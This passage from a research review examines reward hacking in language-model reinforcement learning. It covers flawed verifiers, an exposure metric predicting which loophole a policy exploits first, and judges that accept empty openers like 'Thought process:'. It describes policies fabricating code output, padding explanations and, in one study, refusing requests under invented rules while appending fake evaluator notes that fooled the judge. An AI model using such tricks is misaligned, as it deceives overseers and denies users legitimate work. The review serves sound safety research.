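Systematic false positives led to a plateau or a collapse. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100 per cent by about step 50. Almost every response then received the full reward, so the reward no longer favoured more precise answers. The two keywords had very different effects because the policy learned different behaviour along with each word. It put "Certainly" at the start of mostly sound reasoning, but with "python" it wrote code, didn't run it, and made up the output. One such response gave −33.054 for the sum above, which equals 79.637.

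To predict which flaws cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$. Let $S_t$ be the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y)$ the advantage that response $y$ would get from the exact verifier. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

A positive value means that responses with the trigger are correct more often than others. The researchers measured it for 149 three-token phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of OLMo's responses. They then trained one model for each of the 30 phrases with a positive value and for a random quarter of the 119 with a negative value. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

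| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that appeared with correct answers became more common and caused a plateau, whether they were rare or frequent at the start. A frequent phrase that appeared with wrong answers caused a collapse, in which the policy repeated its instructions without giving an answer. A rarer phrase with a similar conditional advantage did no harm, because learning to answer correctly eliminated it before it could spread.

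The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted the quality of the trained policy. Egashira and colleagues restricted the verifier to accepting approximate answers that erred in only one direction, which halved the accepted range. The narrower range produced fewer false positives at the start of training but worse policies, possibly because it pushed them towards consistent over- or underestimation.

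How reliably a trigger was rewarded also mattered. When the estimator accepted only 80 per cent of wrong responses with "python", training was slow but didn't collapse completely, and at 50 per cent the policy stopped exploiting the flaw. When the trigger works only some of the time, a correct answer earns more on average than the trigger alone, so the policy can still gain from accuracy.

The same broad pattern appeared across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but the starting policy could change the outcome. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the flaw involving that word had no effect on it. However, most tolerances for approximate answers made it collapse, perhaps because it could already get close to the right answer. All the experiments used a single arithmetic task and flaws chosen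 by the researchers, whereas natural verifiers are likely to have several flaws that interact.

### Errors tied to particular questions

Some systematic errors offer the policy little to exploit. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, incomplete tests in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.20. Over 800 training steps, the false positives did not spread.

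Wrong reference answers can do more harm. Zhu and Kang replaced correct references with mistakes the model itself had made. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10 per cent of the references and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. Even complete replacement left some useful signal, partly because 16.4 per cent of the supposed mistakes were correct answers that the original checker had rejected. Egashira and colleagues report that random reference answers made performance collapse in the same study.

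### A task with a computable true reward

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of experiment from final answers to explanations. It used authorisation gates, which are lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. A program can check all 124,416 combinations of these features.

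The policy had to explain a gate's decision by citing the features responsible. A set of features is sufficient if their values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take, and a sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would break that guarantee. The true reward combined precision, the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal set, with recall, the largest share of any single minimal set that the explanation cites. Excessive length and a wrong decision carried penalties.

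The researchers then built seven kinds of degraded verifier and measured each one's selection error before training. This is the probability that, of two explanations with different true rewards, the verifier gives the worse one a higher score, with a tie counting as half. They trained Qwen3-4B against each verifier for 150 steps, starting from a true reward of 0.731. Two values in the last column are for two random seeds:

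| What the verifier does | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Scores explanations exactly | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Rewards sufficiency, ignoring irrelevant features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards recall without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature's citation 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature's citation 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
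| Misreads each feature's citation 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Confuses features within a group | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to identify citations | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier had an obvious loophole, since adding irrelevant features to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. The policy learned to pad its explanations with such features. In the first run, the proxy reward reached 0.940 on new gates while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when three determined the decision. The explanations did not get longer, so a check on word count would have missed the padding. The recall verifier also encouraged padding.

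The verifier that checked only the decision gave almost every response the full reward, because almost every response stated the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. Citation noise at rates of 15 and 30 per cent left the policy worse than it was before training. The $J$ formula doesn't cover this noise, because the noise alters the list of cited features instead of flipping the final reward. Its effect therefore depends on which features the explanation cites.

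The verifiers in the last three rows did little or no harm. The verifier with a missing rule underrated explanations by more than 0.3 on average, yet training with it produced policies about as good as training with the exact verifier. Group-normalised advantages depend on how responses in a group compare, so a verifier can be badly wrong about their absolute quality and still reward the right behaviour. The language-model judge did no measurable damage in its single run. It ranked the policy's explanations fairly well, although it initially overrated them, which had led the researchers to expect exploitation.

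Arunkumar and colleagues summarised the results with a formula. Damage is the final true reward under the exact verifier minus that under the degraded one, $s$ is the selection error, and $u$ is the share of steps that produce an update:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\,s\,u.$$

They fitted $\beta = 1.81$ for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and $\beta = 0.77$ for those that underrate them. For the same ranking error and number of updates, overrating therefore did about 2.3 times as much damage. The formula explains why the decision-only verifier was not the most damaging despite having the worst selection error, but it underestimates that verifier's damage by about half. The researchers fitted the formula after seeing the results, so they needed a second set of runs to test it.

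The replication used different software, several training configurations and a second model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency verifier again did damage in all ten runs, and in seven the damage exceeded two standard errors. The damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and the coefficients of the formula were also much smaller. Overrating again did more damage than underrating, but the 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two effects ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The starting policy mattered, as a better-trained version of Phi lost 0.087 and the weaker version lost 0.017. Differences in numerical precision, the number of trainable parameters and the length of training did not explain why the damage was smaller than in the original runs.

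The policy also padded its explanations of real authorisation rules it had not seen. These padded explanations had the highest combined score of any version tested, at 0.779, so a designer who looked only at that score would have chosen the exploitative policy. The score was high because recall was 0.965 and the precision of 0.702 lowered it only slightly.

### When an error is harmless or even helpful

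Ranking accuracy counts every mistake in an ordering equally, but Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that policy gradients don't. In the simplest version of their model, each response has its own score inside the policy, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the response more likely. If $r(y)$ is the proxy reward of response $y$ and $V$ is the policy's average proxy reward, the logit of $y$ changes at the rate

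$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big).$$

Training makes a response more likely if its reward is above average, and the probability rises faster if the response is already common. Overrating a bad response is therefore harmless if its reward stays below the starting average. An error on a very rare response also has a negligible effect for a limited time. However, the proof requires the response's initial probability to be exponentially smaller for longer training runs, so it offers no lasting protection against a rare exploit.

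The beneficial errors are those that underrate mediocre responses. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 30 per cent, and all others have a reward of 0. The average reward is then 0.16. The mediocre response's logit grows at a rate of 0.102 and the best one's at 0.0084, about twelve times more slowly. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can become stuck near mediocre responses for an arbitrarily long time. If the estimator wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, the average falls to 0.01, and the policy moves away from the mediocre response and towards the best one.

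By the same reasoning, overrating a poor response can slow learning even if its score is too low for the policy to settle on it. Shang and colleagues also found that partial credit can hinder a policy when partly correct responses are much more common than fully correct ones. They developed versions of ranking accuracy that weight mistakes by likely harm. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary ranking accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. The proofs apply only to a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a neural network.

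### The dispute over random rewards

Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can improve even when the verifier flips a coin for each response. This is unexpected because $a$ and $b$ are then both 0.5 and $J$ is 0, so training should achieve nothing on average. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and most of the gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

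Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping. Clipping typically caps the increase in a token's probability at 20 per cent per update, so a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. This favours behaviour that is already common, such as Qwen's reasoning in code, which happens to help it with mathematics.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from their first 60 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B 3.8 per cent. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the training on newly generated calculations, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards gave unstable results and inverted rewards caused a rapid collapse, much as the $J$ analysis predicts.

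Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cap affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and accuracy often rose without it. Random rewards also improved a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, but not a smaller Qwen-Math model whose training data might also have included the test. They conclude that stronger models benefit more, because random rewards misdirect less of the credit that correct responses should receive.

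This argument explains stability better than it explains improvement. Coin-flip rewards give correct responses no extra advantage on average, however strong the model is. A model that is nearly always right loses less only because it had less signal to lose. The evidence against contamination is also incomplete. Chen and colleagues note that both the base model and the teacher of their successful Llama model showed contamination on MATH-500. They also cite Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the reported gains to algorithmic heuristics and the way researchers measured accuracy.

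*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training models with coin-flip rewards on strings of random tokens. When the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the outcome changed sharply in OLMo-2 as well as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One explanation is that the instruction brings out useful behaviour the model already has, and some random updates happen to reinforce it.

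A Qwen model's improvement under a flawed reward is weak evidence that the reward is good enough, especially on an old benchmark. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies they counted that train a policy use a Qwen model. Comparing each result with a run on random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on the estimator. Lv and colleagues in effect made this comparison. Their model learned nothing when half of the rewards were reversed, so its improvement when 40 per cent were reversed probably did depend on the reward. Egashira and colleagues' results are less exposed to memorisation because a program generated new problems for every step. OLMo also reached the same plateaus and collapses as Qwen in their experiments.

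## Which flaw does a policy find first?

A language-model judge may wrongly accept many kinds of worthless response, but a policy trained against it usually exploits only one or two. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) proposes a way to predict which kind the policy will exploit first. Training can reinforce a kind of worthless response only if the policy writes one and the judge accepts it. A developer can measure how often each happens before training starts.

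For a pattern $f$, let the propensity $p_f$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that consist mainly of that pattern, and let $\rho^+_f$ be the share of them that the judge accepts. If each training step uses $N$ responses, the pattern's exposure is

$$E_f = N\,p_f\,\rho^+_f,$$

the number of rewarded responses with the pattern to expect per step at the start of training.

In one run with 256 responses a step, the judge accepted 90 per cent of responses that merely asserted that the answer could be proven correct. It accepted only 61 per cent of those claiming that the policy's "advanced algorithms" had found the answer correct, but the policy made this claim more often, in 2.13 per cent of its responses compared with 0.59 per cent for the proof claim. A typical step therefore contained 5.5 algorithm claims, 3.3 of them rewarded, and 1.5 proof claims, 1.4 of them rewarded. The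 policy began to exploit the algorithm claim at step 60 and never exploited the proof claim.

### How the experiment separated the two rates

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model that almost never writes such patterns unprompted. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted 14 of them by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of the answers with fixed strings. The strings included a lone "{", the words "Thought process:", a fake system notice and random characters. The researchers made three starting policies and rotated the patterns' frequencies, so that each pattern made up 0.3 per cent of the examples for one policy, 1.2 per cent for another and 4.0 per cent for the third. A pattern's propensity therefore varied between policies, while each judge's false positive rate for it stayed the same.

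They measured the false positive rates by submitting each string as the answer to 471 problems, and the propensities by sampling 4,000 responses from each starting policy at each level of difficulty. They recorded every exposure before training each policy for 300 steps of GRPO, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and a rule-based checker as the gold judge. They considered exploitation to have begun when wrong but accepted responses with a given pattern had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive evaluations.

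Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, two levels of difficulty and the three starting policies. Nine tested three more judges on hard problems, and the other three used a policy with no planted patterns.

### Exposure compared with each rate alone

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false positive rate in six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it had neither the highest false positive rate nor the highest propensity.

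The researchers also tested whether exposure separates exploited patterns from the rest. They used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one. In the 24 core runs, it was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the false positive rate and 0.847 for propensity. The false positive rate does well partly because it easily rules out the many patterns that a judge almost never accepts. Identifying which of the remaining patterns the policy exploits is harder, and exposure has a clearer advantage there.

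A judge's overall accuracy did not help predict whether the policy would exploit it. Ranking less accurate judges as more exploitable gave an AUROC of 0.379, which is worse than chance. Of two related judges that Huang and colleagues had compared, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three hard runs and the less accurate judge in only one of them.

The 12 exploited runs share three starting policies, so they provide less independent evidence than the count suggests. Six further runs each had a new starting policy with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that exposure and one of the single rates predicted different winners. The table shows one run for each pair:

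| Judge | Pattern | Propensity | False positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Algorithm claim | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| | Proof claim | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Proof claim | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

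Exposure predicted which planted pattern the policy exploited first in all six runs. However, the researchers trained only starting policies for which the prediction was clear, and the pattern exploited first had 2.3 to 3.8 times the exposure of the other. The runs therefore provide little evidence about cases where the two patterns have nearly equal exposure.

Four more runs repeated earlier ones with a rule that rejected one pattern. Exposure predicted the winner in three of the four runs, and the false positive rate predicted it in none. In two of the runs, blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most often left the winner unchanged. In the other two, blocking the original winner led the policy to exploit something else, with a delay of only 10 and 20 steps.

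Exposure's prediction was wrong in one of those last two runs. It ranked the fake system notice first, but the judge accepted only 30 per cent of responses with the notice, compared with 26 per cent of the starting policy's responses overall. Responses with the notice therefore scored barely better than average, so training would have reinforced it only weakly.

Exposure also gives a rough estimate of when exploitation will begin. In the main runs, the first exploited pattern reached the threshold at about step $280/E_f$, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps this took. One explanation is that the policy needs a certain number of rewarded examples, although that number varied from 234 to 804. For the algorithm claim in the first example, the prediction was step 82, with a 90 per cent range from 44 to 153. In all six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation began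 within the predicted range but earlier than the central estimate.

### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Lyu and colleagues classed a problem as hard if the original model solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved it five to seven times. In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones. No pair showed the reverse, and patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread on easy problems.

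The group-normalised advantage explains much of the difference. In a group of eight, it is 2.65 for a response that is the only one accepted, but 0.38 for each accepted response when seven are accepted. A false positive therefore tends to get a larger advantage on a hard problem, where it is often the only accepted response in its group, than on an easy problem, where correct answers are accepted too.

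Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 per cent of responses to hard problems and 61 to 67 per cent of responses to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems that it had on easy ones. The judges were no easier to fool on hard problems, since they accepted 14.7 per cent of responses with planted patterns at both levels of difficulty.

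Rejected exploits count too. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of all responses, a response with pattern $f$ has an average advantage of roughly

$$\frac{\rho^+_f - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

For the algorithm claim, which has a false positive rate of 61 per cent, the average advantage is about 0.98 when $q$ is 21 per cent and about −0.06 when $q$ is 64 per cent, so training strongly reinforces the claim on hard problems and slightly discourages it on easy ones. When Lyu and colleagues multiplied the average advantage by propensity, the AUROC rose to 0.993, mainly because the new score gave less weight to patterns on easy problems.

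Omitting the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would only narrow the gap. An accepted response would still have an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones. Difficulty may not account for the whole effect, because the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources and the researchers did not train on problems from a single source. But work on other tasks also suggests that difficulty matters. Gupta and Joshi report that policies with write access to their evaluator return to hacking after failed attempts most readily when legitimate reward is scarce.

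### How another flaw takes over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so we can't use it to predict what happens once the first exploit has spread. In the table's Qwen2.5-7B run, "{" spread first, but "Thought process:" began to spread ten steps later and had replaced "{" by step 300.

The change follows from the same formula. At the start, the judge accepted about a fifth of all responses, so both patterns scored well above average, and "{", the more common one, collected rewards faster. As "{" filled the groups, the average acceptance rate approached the 69 per cent rate for "{", so another "{" earned almost no advantage. The judge accepted "Thought process:" 86 per cent of the time, so that pattern was still above average and continued to become more common.

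In six runs across the whole study, a new pattern later took over from the old one, and each time the new pattern had a higher false positive rate. This can only happen if the policy is still writing the better-rewarded pattern. In the first run in the table, the proof claim had disappeared from the policy's responses before it could take over, so the algorithm claim kept its lead despite its lower acceptance rate.

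### How much depends on planting the patterns?

Before any patterns were planted, only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge accepted every one, their combined exposure would be below 0.03, or about eight rewarded responses in 300 steps. All three runs with planted patterns led to exploitation, and none of the three matching control runs did. The controls show that exploitation without planted patterns was rare at this scale, but a much longer run might collect enough rewards to start it.

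Planting is also an imperfect test of cause and effect. In the main runs, the strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, which may have taught the policy to give up on problems more generally. Exploitation did rise with dose in the core runs. Out of 112 cases at each dose, there were none at the lowest dose, two at the middle dose and seven at the highest. The trend narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

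Contaminated training data can have a similar effect by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) studied number puzzles in which a model can either find the solution or alter the test that checks it. When as little as 1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contained hacking, the behaviour could return during reinforcement learning. But this depended on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that two of six contaminated models, both from the Qwen family, began hacking within 100 steps, and that two of eight uncontaminated models also learned to hack.

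Policies can find a judge's flaws unaided. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a yes-or-no judge in which five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. The runs differed only in their random seed, which suggests that chance affects whether a policy finds a rare flaw.

Exploitation also occurs in larger models and outside mathematics. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested one policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems with whole-number answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on medical questions in which a weak judge checked each response against a list of criteria. Among the criteria that the weak judge newly credited during training, the share that stronger judges agreed the response did not meet began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points for policies of three sizes, including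 14 and 32 billion parameters. The experiment did not measure exposure, so it is unknown whether exposure would have predicted the order of the exploits in these larger models.

### How long policies take to discover injected biases

Researchers can also study how a policy discovers flaws by adding a known bias to the judge and leaving the policy alone. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on general instructions from the VerInstruct dataset and medical questions from HealthBench. One judge scored each response from 0 to 1, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The first judge's score stood in for the true reward.

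The researchers dated the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus had clearly raised the reward and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. This is the odds that a successful response has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, so a value above 1 means the feature tends to accompany success.

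| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio | Start of hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | step 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |
| VerInstruct | Blessing phrases | – | none observed |
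| HealthBench | Fixed format | – | none observed |

Within each task, the policy discovered a bias sooner when the feature accompanied good responses. Similarly, Egashira and colleagues found that phrases associated with correct answers spread even if they start out rare. This association matters less for the patterns that Lyu and colleagues planted, because a response that consists of "{" can't also solve the problem. But a good answer can include a blessing or a favoured word, and normal training may then make that feature more common before the bonus has much effect.

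The odds ratio leaves out how often a feature appears, which is half of what exposure measures. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy missed two of the biases because it hardly ever wrote the relevant features on those tasks, as the exposure account would predict. With only six dated cases, the experiment can't separate the effect of a feature's frequency from the effect of its association with success.

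The policy discovered a bias sooner when the bonus was larger. When the bonus rewarded particular words on HealthBench, hacking began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. The damage also varied by bias. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. With the bonuses for particular words and for blessings, the model still improved slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively.

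Once the policy had found a bias, how fast it spread depended on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format in 66 per cent of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95 per cent. On VerInstruct, the format's share of high-scoring responses took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent with each of the three bonuses the researchers used.

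## How do policies fool reward models and language-model judges?

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) reports a training run in which a policy fooled a language-model judge with two words, even though the judge had the reference answer. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 30,000 questions from a collection of web instructions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was about ten times as large. It received the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and replied yes or no.

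During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply, despite a KL penalty. Zhao and colleagues then gave the final policy 5,000 other questions. It answered 94.26 per cent of them with only "Thought Process:", and most of its other responses were similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90 per cent of these responses. At that rate, the policy gets more reward on average from an opener than from an honest attempt on any question where the judge would accept less than 90 per cent of its honest attempts.

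### How often judges accept an empty answer

To test whether other judges had the same flaw, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten worthless responses to every question in five test sets, three of them mathematical. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. General-purpose judges had instructions to reject any unclear or incomplete solution.

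The table compares the results with each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a set of ordinary responses that people graded. It omits two judges that Zhao and colleagues retrained to reject such inputs.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0% | 76.9% | 92.0% |
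| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 80.2% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Multi-sub RM, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for marking, are almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts worthless ones about 60 times as often. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 92 per cent or more improved a policy, while those at 81 per cent or less made it worse. The judge in the collapsed run would have passed the 92 per cent threshold on VerifyBench. Such test sets contain answers from models that were trying to solve the problem, so they provide little information about how a judge treats responses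 that make no attempt.

Average rates can also hide a serious flaw. On problems from the AIME competition, General-Verifier accepted "Solution" 0.1 per cent of the time and "Thought process:" 87.0 per cent of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank space on one set of general questions, but accepted it on 57.7 per cent of the competition problems in MATH. A developer who tried only one phrase on one test set could easily have missed either flaw.

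Blocking the known phrases is unlikely to be enough. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for sentences close in meaning to the English openers and tried six of them on GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." on half of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Gupta and Joshi describe a stronger search by Li and colleagues, who drew tokens from each judge's own output distribution and found some that raised the false positive rate above 90 per cent for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. That rate is an upper bound, as more realistic additions to a response succeeded 27.5 to 58 per cent of the time against judges based on Llama and at most 23 per cent against those based on Qwen and Gemma.

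### Why a larger judge may be easier to fool

Larger judges were sometimes easier to fool. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest false positive rate, but only because it was a poor judge that rejected most responses. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, then rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judge models sometimes solve the problem themselves and reply yes if their own solution matches the reference answer, without properly evaluating the response. They noticed Claude 4 Sonnet doing this and tested the idea by removing the question from the prompt, which leaves the judge nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 87.6 per cent to zero on GSM8K, from 78.7 to 2.8 per cent on MATH and from 54.0 per cent to zero on AIME. On NaturalReasoning, a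 set of open-ended questions, it fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 per cent.

If this explanation is right, judges should also give fewer false positives on problems they can't solve. Qwen2.5-72B fits this prediction, with its lowest false-positive rate on AIME, the hardest of the three mathematics sets, but Llama-3-70B and Claude 4 Sonnet both accepted more worthless responses on AIME than on GSM8K. Solving the problem may therefore be one of several causes of false positives.

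Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues had judges write out their reasoning five times and took the majority verdict. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent. On GSM8K, the share of worthless responses that the smaller model accepted rose from 12.8 to 87.6 per cent. Written reasoning gives a judge more opportunity to solve the problem itself, which might explain the increase.

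### Rule-based, generative and discriminative verifiers

Huang and colleagues compared how different types of verifier fail. A generative verifier is a language model that writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. A discriminative verifier directly classifies the response as correct or incorrect. According to Gupta and Joshi, simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 77.9 per cent of cases, whether or not the verifiers had been fine-tuned, while discriminative verifiers remained robust.

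The difference between generative and discriminative verifiers persisted in training. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned a generative verifier to mark mathematics more accurately, but a policy learned to exploit it. Near step 450, the training reward began to diverge from the reward a trusted checker would have given. The discriminative verifier and rule-based checkers were not exploited in this way, but the rule-based checkers' false negatives limited what the policy could learn. On general science questions, they recognised only 35 to 58 per cent of correct answers. Adding a model to re-examine the answers they rejected improved the trained policy by 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7 per cent.

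A judge that gives only a verdict is not necessarily safe. Most of the judges that Zhao and colleagues tested replied with a bare yes or no. Li and colleagues' judge did too, and within about 170 steps some policies in the experiment described earlier learned to satisfy it with empty responses. For Huang and colleagues' discriminative verifiers, training may have mattered more than the form of the output. Gupta and Joshi note that some weaker policies in the study could not produce the patterns that fooled the verifier.

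### An experiment with reasoning judges

Unlike mathematics problems, general requests such as writing an essay have no reference answer, so the judge has to assess quality without one. Developers hope that a judge that reasons at length will be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges from Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

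The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to predict the gold judge's score directly. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores (distillation). Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for predicting the score accurately, but its main benefit was to reduce malformed verdicts from 5–10 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

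Each judge then supplied the only reward for training three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The policies trained for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO, and the gold judge scored their responses to 1,000 held-out prompts during training.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually showed severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline and raised the peak. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, and the gold score declined with all four.

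With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, which by the usual standard of these experiments means the judges worked. The rise was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

### What the policy had learned

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge stopped doing what users asked. It refused each request, claiming that a platform policy prohibited it, then made up a policy that banned exactly that request. It also inserted a line suggesting that the response had ended, followed by text that resembled an evaluator's notes and praised the refusal as correct and helpful. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in more than 100 responses they checked by hand.

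In one case, the user wanted at least 350 words about habits that lead to success. The policy refused, citing an invented rule against essays of any length. In its reasoning, the gold judge treated the rule as real and concluded that a refusal was appropriate. It also noted that the response contained nothing adversarial, and gave it 9 out of 9.

Preliminary runs had already produced adversarial responses, so Liu and colleagues had included a warning about this kind of manipulation in the gold judge's prompt. They had marked where the response began and ended, told the judge to treat everything between the markers as the response, and asked it to give a very poor score to any attempt at manipulation. After discovering the new pattern, they rewrote the prompt several times and added rules aimed specifically at it, but the gold judge still failed to detect the pattern.

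Extra reasoning ability doesn't necessarily help with this kind of error. The essay request and the refusal were easy to understand, but the judge mistook where a piece of text came from. A language model reads its instructions, the user's request and the response as one sequence of text, so a response can include sentences that look like instructions or background facts. Once the judge had accepted the false rule, it reasoned soundly to the wrong score. The policy also had more than a million scored attempts to find wording that worked, whereas the researchers had a few attempts at writing a better prompt.

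### Why the gold judge shared the flaw

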